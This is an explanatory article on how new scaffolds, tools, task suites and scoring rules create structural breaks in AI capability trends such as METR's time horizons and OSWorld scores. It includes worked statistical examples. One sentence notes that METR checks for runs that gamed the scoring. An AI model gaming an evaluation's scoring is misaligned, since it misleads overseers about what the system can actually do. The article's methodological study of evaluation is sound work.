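# Structural breaks from new tooling in AI capability time series

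## What a capability series measures and how new tools can break it

A capability series is a set of measurements of AI ability, ordered by the release dates of the models. Forecasters fit a line to the past points and extend it to estimate when AI systems will reach some level of skill. A structural break is a date at which the parameters of the process behind a series change, so one fitted line no longer describes the points on both sides. The term comes from econometrics, where the usual causes are events such as a war, an oil shock or a new way of computing a price index. In AI series, many candidate breaks come from new tooling, such as software that lets a model run code, a browser it can operate, or a longer set of test tasks.

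Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an example of the forecaster's problem. In January 2026, the best AI system on the software tasks of METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, succeeded about half the time at tasks that take a human engineer about five hours. That task length had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra allowed for a possible recent speed-up and made a median forecast of 24 hours. Within weeks, a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, was measured at about 12 hours, more than half of the doublings she had expected for the whole year. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. The higher estimate could be explained by faster progress, or partly by the shortage of hard tasks.

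Each score in a capability series depends on the model, the scaffold and the task suite, and all three change over the years. Forecasters mistakenly extend the trend line as if it described only the models.

### What goes into one score

The model is the trained network, which a developer releases under a name on a certain date. On its own, it only takes in text or images and outputs text. To carry out a task, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, manages its context (the material it has in view) and runs its loop of actions. In this loop, the model proposes a command, the scaffold executes it and returns the output, and the model proposes the next command. The interface is the channel between the system and its task, such as a text prompt, a command line, or a screen with mouse and keyboard.

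*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the paper that introduced METR's series, treats the model and scaffold together as one "agent". Most of the models ran in the same basic scaffold, which provided Python and Bash commands and simple context management. OpenAI's o1-preview and o1 ran in a slightly different one because they seemed to struggle with tool use. So even in the original chart, some neighbouring points come from different scaffolds.

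A task suite is the fixed set of tasks and scoring rules that an evaluator uses to measure a series. Elicitation is the effort put into prompts, scaffold, tools and token budget (the amount of text a model may process and produce) to bring out what a model can do. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR does this. Its staff try a new model on a small development set of tasks, choose a scaffold that suits it, and fix failures unrelated to its ability. Then they run it six independent times on each task in a separate, larger test set, look for runs that gamed the scoring, and check whether the model had enough tokens. An evaluator who did less of this would get a lower number for the same model.

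Trend lines usually run through frontier models, meaning models that beat all earlier ones on the same measure when released. Which models count as frontier depends on which ones an evaluator has measured. In May 2026 METR had no figure for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, and it warns readers against treating its list as a complete record. If an evaluator skips a strong model, the next one it measures will look like a bigger jump than it was.

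### The time horizon and the ECI

METR's series tracks the 50% time horizon: the human completion time of tasks at which a fitted curve gives a model an even chance of success. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. For 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite of January 2026 no valid timing existed, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and an expert's value stands in. The models then attempt the same tasks, and for each model METR fits a logistic curve:

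p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time a task takes a human, p is the probability that the model succeeds at it, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β measures how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracketed term is zero, so p is one half. The fitted values of h and β are those that best match the model's record of successes and failures.

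If a model has h = 60 minutes and β = 1, the bracket for a 15-minute task is log 60 − log 15 = log 4, or about 1.39 in natural logarithms, and p is 80%. For a four-hour task, the bracket is −1.39 and p is 20%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was close to this invented model. Kwa and colleagues put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at around 15 minutes.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an AI system works before it stops. A system's chance of success can also vary among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. METR reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

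The doubling time is one divided by the slope of a line fitted to the base-2 logarithm of h against release date. If a model released in January 2024 has a horizon of 30 minutes and one released in March 2025 has a horizon of 2 hours, the horizon has doubled twice in 14 months, so the doubling time is 7 months. Kwa and colleagues ran this regression on models from 2019 to early 2025 and found a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extends METR's measurements to November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on that update, gives a horizon of about a working week for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, on a suite with much longer tasks.

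Nguyen and Fithian stress that release dates do not affect the horizon estimates. The dates only determine where each point sits on the horizontal axis. The straightness of the line is therefore an empirical finding, and the method would not keep the line straight if the rate of progress changed.

The doubling time is also less sensitive to measurement error than the individual horizons. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor k, the trend line shifts up or down but its slope stays the same, because log(kh) = log k + log h. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation tried. A constant measurement error therefore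 matters little for forecasting the trend, but an error that changes partway through the series can distort the slope.

The other series is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI, a research group, combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single scale of general ability, using the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). A logistic curve again links a model's expected score on a benchmark to the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty, but Epoch AI estimates that difficulty from the scores, not from human times. The scale has no outside unit. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to those two.

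### A line with a break in it

Let y be the value on the vertical axis, either the base-2 logarithm of a horizon or an ECI score, and from here on let t be a model's release date instead of the length of a task. An unbroken trend is y = a + bt plus some random scatter. A break at date T adds two terms:

y = a + bt + cD + d(t − T)D + scatter

D is a dummy variable that equals 0 for models released before T and 1 for models released from T on, so both new terms are zero before the break. The level shift, c, is the amount by which the series rises above the old line at T, and it doesn't affect the slope. The slope change, d, makes the series grow by b + d per unit of time instead of b, so its effect increases with the time since the break. For time horizons, c = 1 means that all later horizons are twice as long as the old trend implied.

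The equation assumes that all the changes happen on one date, but developers usually adopt a new scaffold over months and train later models to use it better. *Rosetta Stone* also models an acceleration as a single breakpoint, and Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations might be more continuous. The simple version is still useful because most capability series have too few points to support a more detailed model, and it can be hard even to show statistically that c or d differs from zero.

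### Four kinds of disturbance

New tooling can disturb a series through a late start, a level shift, a slope change or a change of measure. An invented series of six frontier models, released six months apart, can be used to compare these effects. The first model has a horizon of 4 minutes, and horizons double every six months. New tooling arrives at month 18. At month 30, a forecaster uses ordinary least squares to fit one straight line to the logarithms of all six readings and extends it to month 54.

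As an example of a late start, suppose that every task requires a web browser and no scaffold offered one before month 18. The first three models fail every task, and the forecaster records their values as 1 minute, the length of the shortest task. The browser's arrival then looks like a burst of growth, although the underlying models kept improving at the same rate. Leaving out the first three models would have given the right doubling time here, but a short record can give an unstable estimate. When Kwa and colleagues used only their longer tasks, models from 2023 on gave a doubling time of about six months, and models from 2024 alone gave about three. They then wrote 66 tasks of under a minute each to extend the series back to GPT-2 in 2019.

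In the level-shift case, a new scaffold at month 18 keeps a better record of what the model has already tried. Every model that runs in it can handle tasks four times as long, so c = 2 doublings. The models keep improving at the same rate as before, so d = 0.

The slope changes only if a tool alters the pace of improvement. Suppose that from month 18 developers can train their models inside the scaffold, on a growing stock of practice tasks, and horizons begin to double every three months.

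Some slope changes come from the scale itself. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI systems and compared this with how long they take people. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A series of models improving at a steady rate would therefore move through that range quickly and then appear to slow down. According to a METR analysis, the times for the longest tasks are probably overestimates, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, and this inflates the horizons of the strongest models. A rough correction lowered the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 by about a third and hardly changed those for models before Opus 4.5. The uncertainty on that correction is large, but an error that affects only the newest models changes the slope of the trend.

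The remaining case is a change of measure, where new tasks, scoring or test setup alter what the number means, whether or not the models changed. At month 18 the evaluator introduces a new suite. Its tasks take people as long as the old ones but are harder for AI systems, and each model's measured horizon is a quarter of what it would have been on the old suite.

| Case | Readings at months 0, 6, 12, 18, 24, 30 (minutes) | Doubling time from one line | Forecast for month 54 | True value at month 54 |
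|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 | 6.0 months | 34 hours | 34 hours |
| Late start, failures entered as 1 minute | 1, 1, 1, 32, 64, 128 | 3.6 months | 233 hours | 34 hours |
| Level shift, fourfold | 4, 8, 16, 128, 256, 512 | 4.0 months | 693 hours | 137 hours |
| Slope change, doubling time halves | 4, 8, 16, 32, 128, 512 | 4.4 months | 257 hours | 2,185 hours |
| Change of measure, readings quartered | 4, 8, 16, 8, 16, 32 | 12.4 months | 1.7 hours | 8.5 hours on the new suite, 34 on the old |

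The level-shift and slope-change series in the table both end at 512 minutes and differ only at months 18 and 24. Two years later, the level-shift series reaches 137 hours and the slope-change series reaches 2,185. A single line fitted to each series gives the higher forecast for the level shift, even though that series will grow more slowly. Least squares spreads the one-off jump over the whole period, so the forecast includes it as continuing growth. For the slope change, least squares averages the slow years with the fast ones, so the forecast is too low.

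The readings that distinguish these two series differ by a factor of four at month 18 and a factor of two at month 24. Real measurements are not much more precise than that. According to METR, the choice of tasks alone often leaves an uncertainty of a factor of two in each direction. Much of this error affects all models alike and so cancels out of the trend, but enough can remain to make a jump look like a change in slope.

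The change of measure makes the forecaster see a slowdown that never happened. This example makes the simplifying assumption that the new suite changed every later reading by the same factor. Revisions can also change the slope of a series. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days.

### Real gains and changes to the test

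A level shift and a uniform change of measure both appear in the equation as a nonzero c, so no regression on the series can tell them apart. The forecaster has to find out what happened at date T, because the two require opposite treatment.

Suppose measured task length doubles every six months, with an additional fourfold jump at month 18. If the jump comes from a scaffold that anyone can install, AI systems really can do longer tasks from then on, so the forecaster should keep the higher level and extend the old slope from there. Dividing the later readings by four would discard a real gain of two doublings and put every future milestone a year too late. If the jump comes from an easier task suite, the later readings do need dividing by four, and leaving them unchanged would put every future milestone a year too early.

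Rerunning an old model under the new conditions measures the size of the jump but doesn't show what kind of jump it is. The month-12 model, which had a horizon of 16 minutes under the old conditions, would show 64 minutes under the new ones whether the change was the note-keeping scaffold or the easier suite. Telling the two apart requires checking, outside the test, whether a person who gives the same model the same tool can get longer pieces of work out of it. This is true of the note-keeping scaffold, while the easier suite involves no tool that a person could give the model.

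Better elicitation falls in between. Users may have had the improved scaffold from month 6, while the evaluator adopted it only at month 18. The gain is then real, but the series shows it a year late and understates the capability of the models from months 6 and 12. METR's chart could have this kind of lag, because the scaffolds its staff choose from include Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI also offer to their customers.

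A single tool can both produce a real gain in capability and change what the series measures. A browser, for example, lets an AI system do work it could not do before, and it lets the evaluator add browser tasks to the suite. The forecaster has to separate these two effects in the resulting jump before extrapolating the trend.

Forecasters should remove the change-of-measure part if they want to know when AI systems will handle a month-long software project. If they are predicting the figure that METR will publish at the end of next year, they should keep it and also guess at the next revision of the suite.

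## Recording how each point was measured and deciding where the series starts

Published charts usually leave out what else changed on the date of a jump, so before fitting a line, the forecaster records the conditions under which each point was measured. The table lists nine fields to record and how a change in each can disturb the series.

| Field | What to write down | What a change can do to the series |
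|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact name, reasoning setting, any stand-in for a retired model | False jump or dip at one point |
| Scaffold | Name and version of the software | Level shift, or a slope change if developers train later models in it |
| Tools | What the model can see and which actions it can take | Late start or level shift |
| Token and time budget | Caps on steps, tokens and hours | Level shift, or a slope change if the cap only stops the strongest models |
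| Attempts | Number of runs, and whether the score is an average or the best run | Change of measure |
| Suite version | Release, number of tasks, date of writing | Change of measure |
| Scoring rule | Pass/fail or partial credit, grader, analysis version | Change of measure, or a late start if nearly every score is zero |
| Source of human times | Timed attempts or estimates | Change of measure, or a slope change if the error grows with task length |
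| Dates of run and release | Both | A gain that appears later than it happened |

Tests in which an AI system operates a desktop computer show how much these entries matter. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, presents 108 long tasks and reports most of these entries for its runs, including a cap of 500 steps and whether the model could send several actions at once. Allowing several actions at once raised the share of tasks Claude Opus 4.7 completed from 13.9% to 18.2%, so a series that mixed the two settings could show a four-point gain with no new model. A step cap can also affect one model and not another. GPT-5.5 completed about 14% of the tasks whether the cap was 150, 300 or 500 steps. Opus 4.7, sending one action at a time, used an average of 318 steps per task and would often have run out of steps under a cap of 150.

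Other teams then run the same tasks under other conditions. The agent in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) could run shell commands inside the test computer, while the official baselines mostly worked through the graphical interface. The grader for the open-ended parts was also a different model.

A change in the scoring rule can produce the largest false jumps. OSWorld 2.0 has a strict score, the share of tasks completed in full, and a partial score, the average share of checkpoints passed. In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 20.6% on the strict measure and 54.8% on the partial one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* later reported 72.6% for the company's new model. According to the leaderboard site Steel.dev, this is a partial score on a subset of a newer release. Plotting it after the strict 20.6% would show a gain of 52 points, compared with 18 points over the earlier partial score,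 and the change of tasks may account for some of those 18.

Published figures can change. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements, so a model's horizon copied in February may differ from the one copied in April.

The number of attempts matters less if the score is an average. METR went from eight runs per task in 2025 to six in 2026, which affects only the precision of its average scores. A best-of-several score is a different measure, because a system that succeeds on 30% of single attempts has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in eight.

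Human completion times need a separate entry because they are least reliable for the long tasks used to test the newest models. METR's January 2026 suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of them. The pseudonymous contributor abstractapplic wrote a task whose human time was estimated, and reports in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (2025) that METR's data gave 18 hours for the easy version and 10 hours for the hard one.

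Comparing a model's release date with the date of the tasks shows whether the tasks could have been in its training data. As abstractapplic pointed out, some of METR's tasks date from around spring 2024, when the trend seems to steepen. When abstractapplic kept only the fully private tasks and METR's shortest ones, the extrapolated date for month-long tasks moved back by half a year with all models included, and by two years with only models since GPT-4o. Only 32 of the longer tasks were fully private, so neither figure is precise, but leaked tasks don't seem to explain most of the trend.

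### Computer use as a late start

The tools field often shows why a series begins when it does. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced 369 tasks in which an AI system uses ordinary programs on the Ubuntu operating system through mouse and keyboard. Earlier tests could not include most of these tasks. Some of those tests consisted of recorded demonstrations, so they marked a correct solution as wrong if it differed from the recording. Others ran live, but only inside a browser or a coding environment, and did not let the system right-click or hold a key while clicking.

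OSWorld runs a whole operating system in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the evaluator can reset before each task. After the task, a script checks the resulting files and settings. *Windows Agent Arena* (2024), which extended this approach to Windows, describes OSWorld and the phone benchmark AndroidWorld as the first benchmarks to use a real operating system.

The first scores depended heavily on the input the model received. GPT-4 completed 12.24% of the tasks when it received the accessibility tree, a text listing of the buttons and fields on the screen. With screenshots alone, the best model completed 5.80%. People who had not used the software before completed 72.36%.

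By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% using screenshots alone, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results. The best entry of any kind scored 90.2%. To compare screenshot-only results, a forecaster should start from 5.80%. On the log-odds scale, log(p/(1 − p)), where a logistic curve is a straight line, the gain is then 4.6 instead of 3.8, about a fifth larger. This comparison is still imperfect because the 2024 runs stopped after 15 steps and the 2026 run after 100.

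The tasks also changed. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) announced a revised version in July of that year. On its project page, *OSWorld*, the lab asks researchers who run the new version to compare their results with the new scores. Epoch AI considers comparisons over time uncertain in value because the lab keeps updating the instructions. The first comparable point is therefore from July 2025, over a year after the first published one.

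Less than a year after that revision, the series was approaching its upper limit. R&D World (2026) lists four leading models between 83.4% and 85.4% in June 2026, with GPT-5.5 at 78.7%. OSWorld 2.0 appeared that month, with tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours, up from about two minutes. Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the old tasks and 20.6% on the new ones. Epoch AI treats OSWorld 2.0 as a separate benchmark, so the new series starts in June 2026, even though models were using computers before then. Claude Fable 5.1 has since reached 41.7% on the strict score, but Anthropic modified the tasks and grading for that run.

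METR's series contains none of this, since no task in its original suite needed a mouse. Time horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, according to a note on the method's limits by one of the first paper's main authors (METR, 2026).

### Zeros at the bottom of the curve

When a test is too hard for early models, their scores bunch near zero and give almost no information about the trend. With β = 1, the logistic curve for time horizons simplifies to p = h/(h + t), where h is the model's horizon and t is the time the task takes a human. If h doubles from one minute to two, the expected number of successes in 100 attempts at one-minute tasks rises from 50 to 67. If h doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, the expected number rises from 0.17 to 0.33, and the evaluator will most likely see no successes in both cases.

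A hundred failures still give an upper limit on the horizon. Assuming independent attempts, a model with a horizon above about 1.8 seconds would succeed at least once in 95% of such tests. The true horizon could be almost anything below that. Statisticians call this a censored observation, meaning a value known only to lie beyond some limit.

Some human times are only lower bounds. A person who gives up on a task after six hours would have needed more than six to finish it. METR leaves such attempts out, partly because many people failed for reasons that don't apply to models. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a co-author of the original paper, suggests including them with survival analysis, a method from medicine for patients whose outcome is not yet known. He thinks this would need more attempts per task. Including the failures this way would lengthen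 the measured times for those tasks.

A model that fails every task has no defined horizon. When abstractapplic dropped METR's shortest tasks and ignored the software's warnings about GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the extrapolated date for month-long tasks was mid-2024, which had already passed.

The baseline score from random guessing is above zero. Thirty of OSWorld's original tasks are impossible by design, and a system gets credit for declaring them infeasible. A program that gave this answer every time would have scored 8.1%, higher than the scores of 21 of the 26 combinations of model and input that Xie and colleagues tested. The differences among those 21 scores are poor evidence of skill with a computer.

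Partial credit can raise scores above zero on tasks that models never finish. None of the plotted models completed any OSWorld 2.0 task that takes people more than 163 minutes, although partial scores on the longest tasks stayed high. But partial credit measures something different from full completion. GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead of Opus 4.7 on the partial score, 49.5% to 48.9%, but well behind on the strict one, 13.0% to 18.2%. Kwa and colleagues found that continuous scoring would nearly double Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon, to almost two hours, which they thought was an overestimate.

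### Tests built to defeat current models

Some benchmarks start near zero because their makers removed tasks that the best available models could already do. Kwa and colleagues give HellaSwag, a 2019 test of common sense, and Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 set of expert questions, as examples.

Suppose a model always answers a third of the draft questions correctly, never answers another third correctly, and gets the rest right half the time. The test's makers run it once and keep only the questions it fails, so its score on the finished test is zero. If someone runs the same model again, it will score about 17%, because it gets a third of the remaining questions right half the time. A different model of equal ability would probably score higher, because the filter removed questions that suited the first model rather than questions that suited it. The start of the series therefore exaggerates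 the speed of progress.

METR does a milder version of this. According to its note on limits, it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. This can still bias the choice of tasks, even though METR tries to make them equally fair to people and models. A forecaster should record which models a benchmark's makers tested while choosing tasks, and leave those models out when estimating early growth.

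### The first points of METR's series

In 2025, METR measured the earliest models in its series on 66 short tasks called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA). In one task, the model picks which of four files is most likely to contain a password. To avoid selecting tasks based on model performance, METR wrote 71 tasks without running any models on them, then removed those that more than one human tester had failed.

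GPT-2 only continues text and cannot operate tools. Rein said an evaluator can instead compare the probabilities GPT-2 assigns to the possible answers, though he could not remember whether METR did exactly that. This method doesn't work for long tasks, and GPT-2's context was too short for METR's scaffold, so METR entered zeros for GPT-2 on all the longer tasks, reasoning that the much stronger GPT-3 had failed them all. Removing these zeros made a negligible difference.

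The other two early points come from substitute models. The original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were no longer available, so METR ran davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI had advertised as equivalent. METR plotted the results at the release dates of the original models.

METR's curve also has no term for guessing. On a four-option question that takes a person three seconds, a model that knows nothing succeeds 25% of the time, and the curve with β = 1 then gives a horizon of one second. Kwa and colleagues say this affects only GPT-2 and GPT-3 and not their main results. The omission would make those two models look better than they were and early growth look slower than it was.

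The task lengths also have a gap, since most SWAA tasks take 2 to 15 seconds and most of the others take more than four minutes. Success rates jump between the two groups. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the method, finds a good straight-line fit between success and task length only within the SWAA range.

When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, it also moved to new evaluation software and re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer public. Re-testing GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have required significant changes to the scaffold, so METR carried over their old values into what it calls a "stitched" trend.

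Including pre-2023 models and SWAA tasks lengthens the estimated doubling time more since the revision. It raised the 2025 estimate from 191 days to 212, or about 11%, and the revised estimate from 131 days to 196, or about 50%.

Having a value for GPT-2 matters more than getting it exactly right. According to METR's note, the slope is pretty similar whether GPT-2's horizon was 0.5 or 3 seconds. A line through only GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, six years apart, would have a doubling time of 5.6 months with the lower value and 7.1 months with the higher. The doubling time changes less in a fit to all the models, so METR's claim is reasonable for the long-run average.

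The GPT-2 measurement leaves some doubt about whether growth sped up. If the time horizon had doubled every 131 days over the four years before GPT-4, reaching GPT-4's 3.5 minutes, GPT-2's would have been under a tenth of a second. The short tasks are METR's main evidence that GPT-2's horizon was longer than that, and therefore that growth before 2023 was slower. But on the multiple-choice questions, correct guesses alone would have hidden a horizon that short.

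### Choosing the first point

One option is to drop the early points. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the series, takes this view, calling their value for forecasting questionable and giving priority to the latest data. Answering a three-second question and completing an eight-hour project also may not belong on one scale. *Where's my ten minute AGI* repeats Tamay Besiroglu's point that a similar analysis based on chess would have given AI systems horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s.

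Dropping early models makes the estimated slope less precise. The standard error of a slope is s/(S√n), where s is the scatter around the line, S the standard deviation of the release dates and n the number of models. Cutting the dates from six years to two, as dropping the pre-2023 models did in 2025, makes the error about three times larger, and having fewer models increases it further. Megan Kinniment of METR, in a reply to abstractapplic, described an early chart based on a few models released within six months of each other. Extrapolating it by 12 months gave a 95% interval from 30 minutes to 2 years. By late 2026, the models since GPT-4 covered more than three and a half years, so dropping the early ones reduces precision much less.

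A second option is to keep the zeros as censored observations. For a measured model, the fit uses the distance between its point and the line. For a model known only to lie below a limit L, it uses the probability of that under the trend:

P(y < L) = Φ((L − a − bt)/s)

Here t is again the release date, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the line passes far below L at that date, this probability is close to one and the zero has almost no effect. If the line passes above L, the zero pulls the line down. This keeps the information that a model failed everything without inventing a value for it, such as one minute.

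Treating a zero score as censored is right only if the model failed because the tasks were too hard. If it failed because it had no browser or mouse, the zero puts no upper limit on what it could have done with that tool. Those points should be left out of a trend in model ability, or rerun with the tool if the model can use it.

The third option is to start at the earliest point whose record matches the later ones on tools, suite and scoring. For METR's January 2026 data, that point is GPT-4 in March 2023, although the match is slightly imperfect because METR ran the new tasks in the old software before OpenAI retired the model. For OSWorld, it is July 2025, which leaves about a year of data before scores approach the upper limit.

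For a forecast one or two years ahead, the third option is usually best, because an error in matching old and new setups can bias the slope more than the extra years of data improve it. The early points are still useful as a check. If the fitted line, extended backwards, misses them by more than their measurement problems could explain, the forecaster has a reason to test for a break. Estimating the average pace since 2019 requires keeping the early points in the series, with their substitutes and guessing rates recorded.

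## Separating the model's gain from the scaffold's gain

When an evaluator tests an old model in an old scaffold and a new model in a new one, the difference in scores combines the effects of both changes. To separate these effects, the evaluator can use a crossed design, which also tests the new model in the old scaffold and the old model in the new one.

### The two-by-two case

As before, y is the value on the vertical axis, so for time horizons, differences in y are measured in doublings. The first subscript is 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, and the second is 0 for the old scaffold and 1 for the new one.

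Model effect: M = y₁₀ − y₀₀

Scaffold effect: S = y₀₁ − y₀₀

Interaction: I = y₁₁ − y₁₀ − y₀₁ + y₀₀

Total change: y₁₁ − y₀₀ = M + S + I

The interaction is how much more the new model gains from the new scaffold than the old model does. In the two invented cases below, the models came out 12 months apart.

| Case | Old model, old scaffold | New model, old scaffold | Old model, new scaffold | New model, new scaffold | M, S and I in doublings |
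|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal help | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 1 hour | 4 hours | 2, 1, 0 |
| More help for the new model | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 1 hour | 8 hours | 2, 1, 1 |

When the new scaffold helps both models equally, horizons double every six months in either scaffold. A chart with only the first and last readings, rising from 30 minutes to 4 hours, shows three doublings in a year, or one every four months. In the second case, horizons double every six months in the old scaffold and every four months in the new one. The chart then shows a doubling time of three months, shorter than in either scaffold.

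The size of the model effect depends on the scaffold used to measure it. In the second case, it is two doublings in the old scaffold and three in the new one. Averaging each effect over its two measurements gives M + I/2 for the model and S + I/2 for the scaffold. This splits the interaction equally but hides its size, so it is better to report M, S and I separately.

Often one of the four readings is missing, usually the one for the old model in the new scaffold, because the developer has retired that model. The evaluator then knows M but can estimate only the sum of S and I.

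The same split works for larger designs. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds, three times each, on 107 medical tasks. Within each scaffold comparison they kept the model files, the serving software and the time limit the same. They write the average score of model m in scaffold h on run r as

y = μ + α_m + β_h + γ_mh + ε

where μ is the overall average, α the model effect, β the scaffold effect, γ the interaction and ε the deviation of a single run. Because every model ran equally often in every scaffold, the squared sizes of these parts add up to the total variation, and each part has a definite share of it. The scaffold and the interaction together accounted for about a quarter. The repeated runs are necessary because, without them, γ and ε would be indistinguishable.

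### When a scaffold changes the slope

Let g be the number of doublings that a model released at date t gains from a new scaffold, and suppose the evaluator switches to it at date T:

g = g₀ + g₁(t − T) + e

If every model gains the same amount, g₁ and e are zero and the switch produces a level shift of g₀, which is the term c in the break equation. If newer models gain more, g₁ is positive and the series also grows faster after the switch, which is the term d. The rest of the gain, e, is specific to each model and unrelated to its release date, so it adds scatter to the series.

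A large interaction is therefore not enough to show a slope change. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of 98 scientific data-analysis tasks, compared four models in both Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 14.1 points higher in Claude Code and Kimi K3 scored 6.6 higher, while Seed2.1 Pro scored 5.6 lower and Gemini 3.5 Flash 15.5 lower. The differences average less than a tenth of a point, but their standard deviation is 13 points. Based on these figures, an evaluator who switched from Codex to Claude Code would expect almost no level shift. But if the next model resembled GLM-5.3-Flash, its score would look like a sudden advance.

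Adding tasks doesn't remove this scatter. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimate how well a benchmark ranks models, using a coefficient between 0 and 1:

reliability = σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MA/n + terms that shrink as tasks are added)

Here σ²_M is the variance of the lasting differences between models, σ²_MA is the variance of the interaction between model and scaffold, and n is the number of scaffolds. The formula omits any scaffold effect that is the same for all models, because it doesn't change their order. On nine agent benchmarks, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but only between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking the models themselves. More scaffolds would make the model rankings more reliable, whereas unlimited extra tasks of the same kind would have raised their reliability by at most 0.10.

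The evidence conflicts on whether stronger models gain more, which would make g₁ positive. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on questions that require web browsing and file reading. Before collecting data, Starace predicted that scaffold choice would matter less for stronger models. On the harder questions, the strongest Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, had a gap of 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds, the largest of any model. But this figure excludes runs affected by a software defect. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points, smaller than the 20 points for the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The simplest scaffold also used a different web tool from the other two. GPT-5.5, another leading model, had a gap of only 6 points.

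*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), in which AI systems wrote scaffolds for weaker models, found the opposite pattern, with stronger recipient models having less room to improve. Part of this comes from measuring in percentage points. A rise from 50% to 75% and a rise from 90% to 96.4% are the same step on the log-odds scale, but the first is 25 points and the second about 6. A forecaster should compute the interaction between model and scaffold on the scale used for the trend, or a gain that is equal for all models can appear to shrink as models get stronger.

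### METR's move from Vivaria to Inspect

In January 2026, METR switched its evaluation software from Vivaria, which it had built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. The prompts and other scaffold details differed between the two. METR enlarged its task suite at the same time, so it ran five models on the old tasks in both systems to isolate the effect of the software. The table shows the results of this real crossed comparison as horizons in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals.

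| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 (4.2–18.1) | 6.0 (2.8–12.4) | −0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (29–94) | 59 (27–114) | +0.08 |
| o3 | 94 (49–171) | 78 (39–150) | −0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 (56–247) | 164 (71–437) | +0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (104–1,285) | 270 (106–1,258) | −0.10 |

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were released 504 days apart. From the first to the second, the horizon rose from 9.2 to 122 minutes under Vivaria, which is 3.73 doublings, or one about every 135 days. Under Inspect, it rose from 6.0 to 164 minutes, which is 4.77 doublings, or one about every 106 days. In the two-by-two formula, with Vivaria as the old scaffold, the model's gain M is 3.73 doublings, the scaffold's gain S is −0.62 and the interaction I is 1.04. If that interaction were real and continued, two-year forecasts based on the two scaffolds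 would differ almost threefold.

The confidence intervals for each model overlap widely, but the overlap alone is weak evidence that the difference is noise. The intervals include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and both systems ran the same tasks. METR notes that the intervals therefore overstate the variation between runs.

A paired t-test is more sensitive because differences in task difficulty mostly cancel out. It takes the difference between a model's success rates in the two systems on each task, then compares the average difference with its standard error. METR found significantly higher scores under Vivaria for GPT-4o and o3, and no significant difference for the other three models. If the software made no difference and the five tests were independent, two or more would reach the usual 5% threshold only about 2% of the time. The software therefore probably affected those two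 models' scores on the old tasks.

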